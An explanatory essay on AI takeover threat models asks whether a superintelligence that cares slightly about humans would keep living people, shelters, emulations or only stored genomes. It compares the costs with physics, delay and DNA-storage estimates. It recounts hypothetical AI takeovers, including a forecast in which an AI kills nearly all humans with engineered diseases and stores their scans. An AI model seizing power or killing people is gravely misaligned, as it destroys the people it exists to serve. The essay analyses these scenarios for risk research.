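# Would a Superintelligence That Cares a Little About Humans Keep Living People or Only Stored Genomes?

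## What would it mean for a superintelligence to keep humans?

Some AI risk researchers expect that AI systems will become far more capable than humanity and may take control of the world. What then happens to people depends largely on the systems' goals. Much of the debate concerns AIs that care nothing for people, but a narrower dispute concerns an AI that cares about them slightly. Such an AI could leave people alive, or it could store only their genomes, which are their complete DNA sequences, and use the Earth for something else.

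One ending of AI 2027, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows what the archive would look like. An AI called Consensus-1 spends months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them within hours, using engineered diseases it has already spread. Robots scan the victims' brains. By 2035 datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders stand where people used to live, and a memory bank holds the genomes and brain scans of humans and other species. The AI keeps the scans for study or possible revival, and it is driven more by research and growth than by concern for anyone's welfare. An AI that did care slightly about humans might still create the same memory bank, or it might build shelters and move people into them before taking the land.

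### The terms, and what the question assumes

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly everything that matters for achieving its goals. Barnett and Scher (2025) use a somewhat lower threshold in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they write that humanity appears to be on course for AI that substantially outperforms human experts in every cognitive domain. An AI that beat each expert at his own subject might still lose to eight billion people acting together, in which case it could not freely choose what to do with them. There could be one superintelligence with a decisive lead or several competing for resources, and *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* allows for both.

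A takeover occurs when AIs that no human directs gain effectively all power. Ryan Greenblatt uses a similar definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a post that prompted much of the recent discussion. His definition covers AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions. It excludes cases where the AIs acquired their power from humans through deals the AIs largely kept, and cases where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

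Most of what such an AI would gain lies far from Earth. The cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, is finite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another essay in this debate, says the only long-run constraints on a superintelligence are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Because of that expansion, distant galaxies keep passing out of range of any probe that has not yet set off. Earth is a minute part of what the AI could acquire, but the later the AI starts, the fewer galaxies it can reach.

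Weak caring is a real preference about humans that is very small compared with the AI's other aims. Greenblatt treats a motivation above one part in a thousand as large. He explained in the comments on the post that an extremely small one means a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Some of his critics there rejected measuring concern as a share of resources at all, and much of the later argument depends on that objection.

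The question assumes that the AI has the power to choose, so that people's survival depends on what it wants and not on what it must do to win a fight. It also assumes that the AI cares about humans, but only a little.

The hard cases are AIs that care somewhat about human survival but do not rank it among their highest aims. There is little disagreement about an AI that does not care at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity while pursuing other goals. The biosphere contains energy that the AI could burn, and whatever it did not burn would freeze once it enclosed or dismantled the Sun. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the AI had no motive of its own to spare people and nobody else gave it one. An AI that ranked human survival among its highest aims is also a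 fairly easy case, because it would sacrifice other goals to protect people.

Soares doubts that AIs will end up caring even a little about humans. He thinks that giving an AI even slight care for us that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Solving that problem means giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

### The options, from an intact Earth to nothing

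The most generous option is an intact Earth, still fit for people and wildlife. Building elsewhere would not be enough to preserve it. Engineers often imagine very advanced civilisations building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, which would cut off the Earth's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difficulty in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a gap in the swarm that followed the Earth round its orbit is physically possible but hard to arrange, and that the collectors' waste heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it away.

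The AI could instead use up the Earth and move people into built habitats, on the ground or in space. Greenblatt notes that a very slight motive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans and wrecking the biosphere, even if it kept people alive in a shelter.

In a variant that needs fewer resources, the superintelligence keeps only a small breeding population, large enough to avoid severe inbreeding, while nearly everyone else dies. In his 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin describes a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions of total disempowerment".

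The next possibility is running emulations, or uploads, which are people's brains simulated on a computer. While the program runs, the emulated person thinks, talks and perhaps has company, but has no biological body. Such a life could be unpleasant. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that digitises every brain, puts the digital people into a simulated environment and leaves them to themselves. The first to master that environment become its permanent dictators.

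A brain-state archive contains the same kind of scans, or the preserved brains themselves, with nothing running. One reason to call this preservation is the patternist view, described in Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, that memories, personality and the self are a complex pattern of information in a person's biology and not the matter that carries it. If that is right, a good enough record keeps something of the person; otherwise, it is only a very detailed description of someone dead. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, suggest that an AI which valued people as historical relics might settle for brains "in amber" or a file that records how people's atoms used to be arranged.

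In a genetic archive, nobody is alive, but the AI keeps human genomes as data or in frozen cells, sperm, eggs or embryos. The only remaining possibility is that it keeps neither people nor records.

An AI could combine these options, for example by keeping a few thousand people alive and storing the genomes of the rest. In Greenblatt's ranking, keeping Earth intact takes more resources than keeping living people in shelters, which takes more than running emulations.

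### What a genome holds and what it lacks

A human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion chemical letters, spread over 23 chromosomes. Most cells carry two versions of it, one from each parent. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, also contain a small ring of DNA, about 16,600 letters long, inherited from the mother. These sequences determine which proteins cells can make and influence when they make them, and so guide the growth of a body, including a brain that can learn.

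Stored genomes contain nothing that the brain learns. Memories depend on the connections between nerve cells, and experience changes those connections without recording the changes in the DNA. Identical twins have practically the same genome but separate memories and often quite different characters. Genes do affect temperament, so a child grown from a dead woman's genome might resemble her in manner as well as in looks. But the child would be something like a twin born very late, and the woman would still be dead.

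A genome also lacks language and culture. It gives a child the capacity to speak, but whether she speaks Tamil or Portuguese depends on who talks to her. An AI could store books and films alongside the genomes, but someone would have to teach the child what they meant.

A genome also can't build a body by itself. An egg supplies the mitochondria and the molecules that run an embryo's first divisions, before the embryo's own genes take over. A womb has to nourish the embryo for about nine months, and then somebody has to raise the child for years. Frozen embryos already have what the egg supplies, but they still need a womb and a family. Sequence data needs an egg as well, and someone must first turn the data back into DNA. If no humans are left, machines have to do all of this.

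The number of genomes in the archive also matters. Two unrelated people's genomes differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a single genome records one individual and very little of the variety in the species.

If every living person died and only a genetic archive remained, the AI could later use the archive to make new humans, but it could not bring back anyone who was alive at takeover, even if it came to want to.

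### Which outcomes count as death and extinction

People in this debate sometimes give different answers to "would the AI kill everyone?" because they classify the archives differently. Greenblatt's definitions are the most explicit. He counts changing a person without informed consent as death if the person would consider the change as bad as dying, or if it turns them into someone extremely different. This matters here because Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with a slight fondness for humans would probably want to edit them, much as kind-hearted people might edit the cruelty out of parasites. Greenblatt also counts uploading someone without consent as death if the person would not be fine with it on reflection, but he doesn't count uploading with consent.

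In the same post, extinction means that every human in the universe dies, in this sense, within 300 years of takeover and because of it. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to end or to turn itself into something very different. He also excludes humans whom the AI creates later and who do not really derive from people living now. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers children grown from stored genomes. On a plain reading, though, if everyone dies within the 300 years, extinction has happened whatever the AI later does with the archive.

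The post itself does not cover scans that nobody runs. A reader raised the case in the discussion beneath it, and a reply there agreed that paused uploads which never resume count as death, but added that an AI with any motive to run them would probably do so, because running a few is so cheap. With that addition, the definitions sort the options like this:

| What the AI keeps | Have the people alive at takeover died? | Is humanity extinct? |
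|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth | No | No |
| People in built habitats | Not those with a place | No |
| A small breeding population | Nearly all | No |
| Running emulations only | Those who would object on reflection | Only if all would object |
| A brain-state archive, never run | Yes | Yes |
| A genetic archive | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |

Participants argued most about the row on emulations. One thought that most people, given their current beliefs, would consider being uploaded without their consent closer to death than to survival, though they might change their minds later. Another pointed out that many religious people would find it worse than an ordinary death. Greenblatt thought the choice made little difference to his estimates.

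A commenter on Soares's post estimated the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, but excluded two cases: an AI that freezes people's brains and revives them later, and an AI that lets everyone live a normal lifespan and then allows civilisation to end. The second case would be extinction by Greenblatt's test, because the last person would die well within three centuries.

Soares is stricter about what counts as keeping humans. He finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he expects most ways of doing this to involve a step that most people would call death. He also doesn't count an "optimized" imitation of humanity as sparing anyone. These distinctions don't matter much to him, since humanity loses the cosmic endowment in all these outcomes. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed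 than about who gets the galaxies. Levin puts extinction and the tiny zoo population in a single category, although only the zoo population is a living species.

### The two arguments

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Soares that killing people would gain an AI such a small share of its eventual resources that even a tiny preference against it would outweigh the gain. Greenblatt reasons similarly and concludes that an AI that cares very slightly about keeping people alive could well do so.

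Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI needs a reason to give up even a negligible amount of resources, and would leave people the energy they need to live only if it preferred their survival to anything else it could do with that energy. An AI with a faint interest in humans might also store only genomes or brain scans, which would satisfy that interest with fewer resources and leave nobody alive.

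## How much would it cost to keep people alive?

Christiano's argument works only if an AI that could go on to settle billions of galaxies would lose little by sparing people. The cost has two parts. Upkeep cost is the energy and matter that people use each year for as long as they exist. Delay cost is what the AI permanently loses because keeping people alive delays its expansion into space.

### Sunlight and food

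The Sun shines equally in every direction, so by the time its light reaches the Earth it has spread over an enormous sphere. If d is the Earth's distance from the Sun, that sphere has an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Dividing the disc by the sphere gives the Earth's share of the light:

R² / 4d² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.50 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

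*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) estimates that a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light by leaving a hole for the Earth.

People's bodies need far less. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares put a person's needs at about 100 watts, which makes 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humanity's metabolism takes this share of its output:

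(8 × 10⁹ × 100 W) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts. The gap is large because almost none of that light becomes human food. About 30 percent reflects back into space. Most of the rest warms the land, sea and air and drives the weather, and people eat only a small part of what plants make from the remainder. An AI that wanted an intact Earth would have to let all the light through, whereas one that only wanted people alive would have to supply food, air and warmth.

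Eight hundred gigawatts is a minimum, though, because people need food, and crops turn roughly one percent of the light that falls on them into food. Growing enough for everyone therefore takes about 80 terawatts of light. Humanity also controls about 12 terawatts of power, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord. The total is 92 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the light that the Earth intercepts.

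An AI that kept people alive might also have to guard them. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, and that taking people apart sounds easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would not use much power compared with the person's own metabolism. If the guards used as much power as the people, the total would double to 1,600 gigawatts, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Guarding could be harder early on, before the AI has machines everywhere, but in the long run the extra power would be negligible compared with the Sun's output.

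### Why delay costs more than upkeep

These are all fractions of one star's light, and a patient AI could gain far more than one star. By "patient" I mean that it values a galaxy settled in ten billion years as highly as one settled tomorrow. The affectable universe, as Ord calls it, is the region that something leaving the Earth now could still reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and he estimates the power available there at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Sun supplies about 10⁻²⁰ of that, the sunlight falling on the Earth about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, and humanity's metabolism would take 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

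Delay shrinks the part of the universe that can be reached, because the universe is expanding. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by one light year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies. A month's delay loses a twelfth as much, or one part in 60 billion.

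| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| Five years | 10⁻⁹ | 15 |

The speed of the AI's probes makes little difference to these shares. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can get only a tenth as far as one at light speed, but its range also shrinks a tenth as fast. Ord finds about the same proportions for any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light.

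A patient AI would therefore lose about four billion billion times as much by waiting a month as by letting the Earth have its sunlight. Upkeep matters mainly at the very beginning, when the AI has little power to spare and giving up any of it slows growth. Suppose its industry starts with the 12 terawatts humanity has now, doubles every year and reinvests everything. Setting aside a constant 800 gigawatts for people would put that industry about 36 days behind. If the AI began setting aside that power only once its industry was a thousand times larger, it would fall less than an hour behind. Real growth would be less regular, but in any such model the power given up early causes most of the delay.

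The AI might also lose less from a delay than the table suggests. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in five billion faster. An AI that needed the time to improve its probes could build homes for people in the meantime and lose nothing. The figures also assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes some evidence against that model, and without the acceleration these limits might not hold.

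An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay. If it valued everything five percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4 percent, some 250 million times the patient AI's loss. Greenblatt allows for this exception in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because such an AI would gain less from one and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

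### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

In a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. By Ord's figures, that range corresponds to delays from five years down to just under two days. Christiano himself guesses the delay is "more like a month than a year", which is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. He thinks the views of Soares's institute, which expects AI to develop much faster, would imply a delay of hours or days. A one-day delay would lose about half a trillionth of the resources, so on those views an AI would give up even less by sparing people.

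Most of the delay in Christiano's account comes from keeping the Earth liveable while industry grows. He considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible and more important danger than a shell around the Sun. Heat alone would eventually become a problem. If fusion-powered factories released heat equal to one percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the planet would warm by about 0.7 degrees. An industry that started at 12 terawatts and doubled every year would pass that level in just over seven years and match all of that sunlight in about fourteen. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have to limit industrial growth on Earth or move it into space well before then.

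Greenblatt also thinks the main downside for the AI would be the delay. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping Earth intact, the most demanding option in his ranking, would probably take less than one billionth of the AI's resources. Emulations might take about one trillionth, possibly less, and shelters would fall somewhere in between.

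If the AI gave up one billionth of its resources, it could accept a five-year delay, which leaves a good deal of time to move industry off the planet. One trillionth would cover less than two days. Scanning eight billion brains that quickly seems very ambitious, unless the AI could do it without delaying construction. An emulation may use far less power than a living body, but if the AI had to stop work while it scanned everyone, emulations could end up using about as many resources as shelters.

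Both men are guessing, and neither models the construction in any detail. Still, Ord's calculation supports the rough size of their figures, because a patient AI would lose less than a billionth of what it could reach even if it were delayed by several years.

Burning the biosphere would also provide some energy. Soares estimates from memory that a square metre of it would yield about ten times as much as a day's sunlight on the same area. The ratio is lower for the planet as a whole, where all living matter holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, a little more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth in one day. That would run a 12-terawatt industry for about fifty years, so the AI could be tempted to burn it early on. Christiano calls this energy a rounding error compared with the month or so that the AI would lose by keeping the planet liveable.

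### What solar collectors would do to the Earth

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion includes only the light that lands on the Earth, and a gap in a Dyson swarm would waste more. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, about 58 million kilometres from the Sun, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres to leave the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. That is roughly one part in 70,000 of the swarm's area, and nearly all the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch some of that light.

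Making the gap follow the Earth is hard because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, as the companion to *If Anyone Builds It* notes. No fixed set of them could stay clear of the Earth's light. A collector at Mercury's distance orbits in 88 days and would overtake the Earth about every 116 days. Each one could turn edge-on or shift its path as it passed, or the AI could leave a whole band of the swarm empty, losing about 0.7 percent of the swarm's area.

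Waste heat is harder to avoid. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as heat, unless it sends some out in another form, such as radio waves. If a nearly complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit gave off its heat evenly, the Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap and a roughly equal amount of energy from the swarm as infrared. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling that power would raise the Earth's average temperature by about 19 percent on the absolute scale, from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. Clouds and water vapour would change the figure, but people could not live outdoors.

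Without a gap, the Earth would receive only infrared. It would freeze, as Soares expects, only if the AI sent most of the energy elsewhere. If the heat came out evenly, the planet would stay warm, but crops would die without sunlight.

Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but trap heat around it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated how much a swarm of ordinary solar cells would warm the Earth. A complete swarm would warm it by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. He told pv magazine that this swarm would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms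 of silicon.

An AI that stopped at Peters's partial swarm to protect the Earth would give up far more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. With 22 percent of the collectors, a project that needed a fixed amount of energy would take about four and a half times as long. If launching the first wave of probes took six months with a full swarm, the partial one would add 21 months, and the AI would lose about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the affectable universe. The sacrifice is large within the solar system, but the loss is still below Greenblatt's ceiling of one billionth. A superintelligence could probably do better by aiming the waste heat away from the Earth or shading the planet, neither of which is part of Peters's design.

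### Using the Earth at the start

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the AI starting out on Earth. Its first factories and computers would be here, and it could boil off the oceans as coolant and turn rock and metal into probes, so leaving the planet alone would slow it down.

Warming all the water in the oceans to boiling point and turning it into steam would absorb about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules of heat. If the AI did this over one year, the oceans would absorb heat at more than 600 times the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. That would be very useful to an AI that wanted to run an enormous amount of computation before it had built much in space. It could mine the Moon or Mercury instead, but it would first have to move machines there and build up industry from a small start.

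How much time this would save depends on how quickly the AI could build in space, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. If sparing the Earth added ten years of delay, the AI would lose two billionths of its resources, twice Greenblatt's upper limit for keeping the planet intact. That share is tiny, but it amounts to about thirty galaxies, and an AI that cared only slightly about humans might or might not give them up.

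### How shelters reduce the cost

Shelters avoid most of these difficulties. People in a sealed habitat with its own lamps, air and cooling don't need a gap in the swarm, and the AI could use the oceans and the rest of the planet without killing them. Shelters also need much less matter. At a generous 100 tonnes per person, habitats for eight billion people would total 8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, less than one part in seven billion of the Earth's mass.

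The AI could also expand at full speed until its factories could build shelters quickly, as long as it didn't make the planet unliveable first. It would then slow down only while it finished the shelters and moved people in, and it could improve their homes later, when it had more resources. A delay of a month or less is therefore plausible for shelters, even if preserving the whole Earth would take years.

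The remaining delay depends on how many people the AI tries to save. Once it has a star's worth of power, it could feed eight billion people almost as easily as ten thousand. But gathering eight billion people from all over the planet would take time, whereas the AI could move ten thousand into a single shelter in a day or two. If it wanted humans to survive but did not much care how many, it could avoid most of the delay by leaving nearly everyone behind.

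## How much would it cost to store genomes and revive people later?

A shelter for ten thousand people would take few of the AI's resources, but the AI would still have to collect, house and feed them. Stored genomes need no food and very little space. The AI could also put off making new people from the archive, which is the difficult part, until it had the power of many stars to spare, or it could never make them.

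### The size of the archive

DNA has four letters, so two bits of data are enough to record each one. A single set of human chromosomes, about 3.1 billion letters, therefore takes up

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits / 8 bits per byte = 775 megabytes

which is slightly more than a compact disc holds. Eight billion such sets come to 6.2 exabytes, an exabyte being a billion gigabytes.

Most cells carry two such sets. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) reports 6.27 billion letters in a man's cell and 6.37 billion in a woman's, because a woman's second X chromosome is longer than a man's Y. To record particular people, the AI would have to keep both sets, which would take about 12.6 exabytes for everyone. If it only wanted to make healthy new people, it could keep one set from each person and pair sets from different people, as ordinary reproduction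 does.

Most of this data is repetition, because people's genomes are so alike. Piovesan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 million letters vary in a typical genome. The AI could store one complete reference genome and, for each person, a list of differences from it. If each difference took 32 bits for its position and two for the letter, a list would take 85 megabytes, and the lists for all eight billion people would take 0.68 exabytes. The data for families could be compressed further. A child's genome consists of long pieces of the parents' genomes, joined at a few dozen points, with some 70 new mutations. If both parents were already in the archive, the child would add about a kilobyte.

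The AI could write all this into synthetic DNA, one of the densest storage materials known. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and a colleague stored data at 215 petabytes per gram, according to Columbia University's *New Coding Strategy Maximizes Data-Storage Capacity of DNA Molecules*. A petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte, so at that density a single set of chromosomes from everyone alive would weigh about 29 grams, about as much as six sheets of office paper.

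Later work has cut the weight much further. In *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeatedly diluted a pool of DNA to find how few copies of each strand they needed to read a file without errors. An average of ten was enough, which gives 17 exabytes per gram and an archive of about a third of a gram. Their largest file was only 18 kilobytes, although they mixed it with enough random DNA to imitate 150 gigabytes of data. An archive for all of humanity would be tens of millions of times larger than those 150 gigabytes. Still, the density is plausible, because living cells store genomes even more compactly. The DNA in one cell weighs about 6.5 picograms, so one cell from each of eight billion people would together contain 0.05 grams of DNA.

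An archive of brain states would be far larger than one of genomes, though nobody knows how detailed a scan has to be. One estimate puts the brain's memory capacity at 2.5 petabytes, according to Discover's *Pushing the Theoretical Limits of DNA Data Storage*. That is about three million times the data in one set of chromosomes. Raw images of a brain would take up much more space. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a 1.4-petabyte electron-microscope scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume.

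| What the AI stores for each person | Data per person | Weight for eight billion people, at 215 petabytes per gram | Weight at 17 exabytes per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences from a reference genome | 85 megabytes | 3 grams | 0.04 grams |
| One set of chromosomes | 775 megabytes | 29 grams | 0.4 grams |
| Both sets | 1.6 gigabytes | 59 grams | 0.7 grams |
| A brain, by the estimate of memory capacity | 2.5 petabytes | 93 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
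| A brain, as raw images | 1,700 exabytes | 60 million tonnes | 800,000 tonnes |

Even 60 million tonnes is very little for an AI that can take planets apart. Shelters for eight billion people, at 100 tonnes each, would weigh more than ten thousand times as much. So saving storage space is an unlikely reason for an AI to prefer genomes to brain scans.

### How long the archive would last

Peter Kazansky's group has written a full human genome into a disc of glass similar to fused quartz, as described in the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024). A very fast laser makes tiny voids in the glass. Each void points in one of four directions, one for each letter of DNA, according to Technology Networks' *5D memory crystal could preserve human DNA for billions of years*. The largest discs hold 360 terabytes. About 17,000 of them would hold one set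 of chromosomes from everyone alive, and 1,900 would hold everyone's differences from a reference genome.

The group expects the glass to keep its data for billions of years, even at high temperatures and under cosmic radiation. It projects this from the material's properties, since the format is little more than a decade old. The disc is now stored in a salt cave at Hallstatt in Austria. Pictures on its surface show the four DNA bases, the double helix and how genes fit into a chromosome, in case whoever finds it shares no language with its makers.

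DNA decays faster than glass. Its half-life is about 500 years, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*, so only about one strand in a thousand would be left after 5,000 years. The AI could start with a thousand times as many copies, which would increase the archive's mass from a third of a gram to less than 400 grams, or it could make fresh copies every few centuries. Cold and dryness also slow the decay greatly. Researchers have sequenced mitochondrial DNA from a bear that died 300,000 years ago, according to *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage*.

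Frozen embryos are harder to store than data but much easier to turn into people. Thaddeus Pierce, born in Ohio on 26 July 2025 from an embryo frozen in 1994, holds the record for the longest storage before a birth. The embryo was stored for 11,148 days, or about 30 and a half years, according to *Ohio couple welcomes baby boy from 30-year-old frozen embryo* (2025). Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives 31 years and 56 days, which apparently includes the pregnancy. The record seems to have stood since then. *After tragedy, a couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News about a September 2026 birth in Athens from an embryo frozen for 22 years, still mentioned the Ohio birth as the one Guinness had recognised.

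Embryos have been stored for up to thirty years and may last much longer. Clinics keep them in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, where chemical reactions practically stop, and an archive could shield them from the background radiation that still damages their DNA. But some don't survive. Of the three embryos the Pierces received from the same donor, one stopped growing after the thaw and another failed to develop after the transfer. The tanks also need topping up, and without staff they would run dry within weeks or a few months. If the AI wanted the embryos, it would have to send machines to the clinics fairly soon after the people died.

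### Keeping people "on ice"

Maintaining the archive takes almost no resources, whether the AI stores data or tissue. But most of what the AI loses by keeping people alive comes from delay, so an archive saves it much only if it also avoids that delay.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter doubted Greenblatt's view that keeping people alive would cost only about a thousand times as much as storing them. That ratio seemed far too small to the commenter, because humans kept alive for generation after generation need food the whole time, while people stored "on ice" need almost nothing and would be turned back on only if the AI ever traded them to somebody.

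Greenblatt replied that what people eat hardly matters, because after a few decades the AI could give humans a whole star using far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources. Delay matters more to a patient AI, and he thought rounding people up and scanning them before they die would delay it about as much as moving them into shelters. The commenter largely accepted this.

His reply works for brains because they decay quickly after death. Nerve cells begin to die within minutes of losing oxygen, and after a day or so at room temperature much of the fine structure is gone. An AI collecting brain scans has to reach people while they are alive or very soon after death, and scanning billions of people before heat or engineered disease kills them is a huge task.

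An AI could collect genomes long after everyone had died, because DNA in bones and teeth lasts for centuries at least, as long as the AI's industry had not yet burned or buried the remains. It might not need to take samples, since current biobank datasets contain hundreds of thousands of whole genomes, according to *Analysis-ready VCF at Biobank scale using Zarr*. An AI that had taken over the world's computers could copy those files while its factories kept working.

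A few thousand genomes might also be enough. Suppose the AI kept both sets of chromosomes from 10,000 people chosen at random. For a variant that appears in one chromosome in a thousand, the chance that all 20,000 copies in the archive lack it is

(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

so the archive would contain practically every variant that is at all common. It would come to 16 terabytes, and one of Southampton's largest discs could hold it more than twenty times over. The existing databases are not random samples, because people of European ancestry are heavily over-represented, and Africans, who have the greatest genetic variety, are under-represented. An AI that cared about this would have to collect more samples, but not billions.

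The critic's intuition is therefore about right for genomes, though Greenblatt has the stronger argument about brains. By Ord's figures, a patient AI that paused for one second would lose 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the resources it could reach. If copying the genome databases delayed the AI by a second and moving everyone into shelters delayed it by a month, it would lose about 2.6 million times as much by keeping people alive. The gap would be even larger if the AI copied the databases without interrupting construction, which is possible. Still, storing only genomes would save the AI just one part in 60 billion of its resources, and whether that would decide its choice depends on how it cares about humans.

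### From a stored genome to a child

If the AI had frozen embryos and living women willing to carry them, it could revive people using ordinary medicine. If it had only sequence data and there were no living people, it would need substitutes for several things that human bodies and families now provide.

The superintelligence would first have to write the DNA. Laboratories chemically make short strands, a few hundred letters at a time, and join them. In 2010 Craig Venter's team used this approach to build a bacterium's genome, about 1.1 million letters long, and put it into an existing cell, which then lived and divided under the new genome's control. Piovesan and colleagues count 46.7 million letters in the smallest human chromosome, number 21, and a full double set of human chromosomes is almost 6,000 times as long as the bacterium's genome. In 2024 the University of Southampton noted that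 nobody could yet create a human, or any other animal or plant, from genetic information alone.

Besides its length, human DNA is difficult to recreate because it winds around proteins and carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off. A plain sequence of letters leaves out these marks. For roughly a hundred genes, an embryo needs the copy from one parent to be active and the copy from the other to be silent, and embryos with the wrong pattern often die or develop serious disorders. The AI could record the marks too, but only if it examined real sperm and eggs, or good data about them, before they were gone.

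The DNA then has to go into an egg. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells and produced healthy pups from them. Human eggs are proving harder to make. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University replaced the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from skin cells, made the eggs shed about half of the chromosomes, and fertilised them. About nine percent developed for six days, and all had abnormal chromosomes. This method also requires a woman's egg, so if no women were alive, an AI would have to build an egg from scratch, grow one from stored stem cells, or use frozen eggs from fertility clinics.

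Pregnancy is probably the largest gap. Scientists have grown human embryos in a dish for about two weeks, and in many countries laws or guidelines stop them there. In 2017, a team in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, starting from a stage comparable to a human fetus of about 23 weeks. In the months between these stages, a placenta has to attach to the womb and supply the fetus through the mother's blood. By the end of 2025, nobody had grown a mammal from fertilised egg to birth outside a mother's body.

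A baby also picks up most of its first gut bacteria from its mother, during birth and afterwards. These bacteria help it digest milk and train its immune system. Laboratory mice raised without bacteria can survive, but only in sterile surroundings and with weak immune systems. Human genomes don't include these bacteria, so the AI would need to store them separately. This should be one of the easier problems, because many gut bacteria survive freezing and their genomes are only a few million letters long, not much longer than the one Venter's team built.

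Someone then has to bring the child up. In Romanian state orphanages in the 1980s and 1990s, children had food and shelter but very little individual attention. Many fell behind in intelligence and had lasting trouble forming attachments, and those who went to foster families early did better. A superintelligence could speak any recorded language and would never run out of patience, but no machine has ever raised a child, and nobody knows how a person would turn out if no other human had ever held them. Only the first generation would have to grow up like this, since its members could raise their own children.

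Much of this was beyond human science at the end of 2025, but none of it is physically impossible. A woman's body builds a child on little more than a hundred watts. A superintelligence could very probably learn to do the same, but if it had to learn by trial and error after everyone was dead, some of the first children might be born badly damaged.

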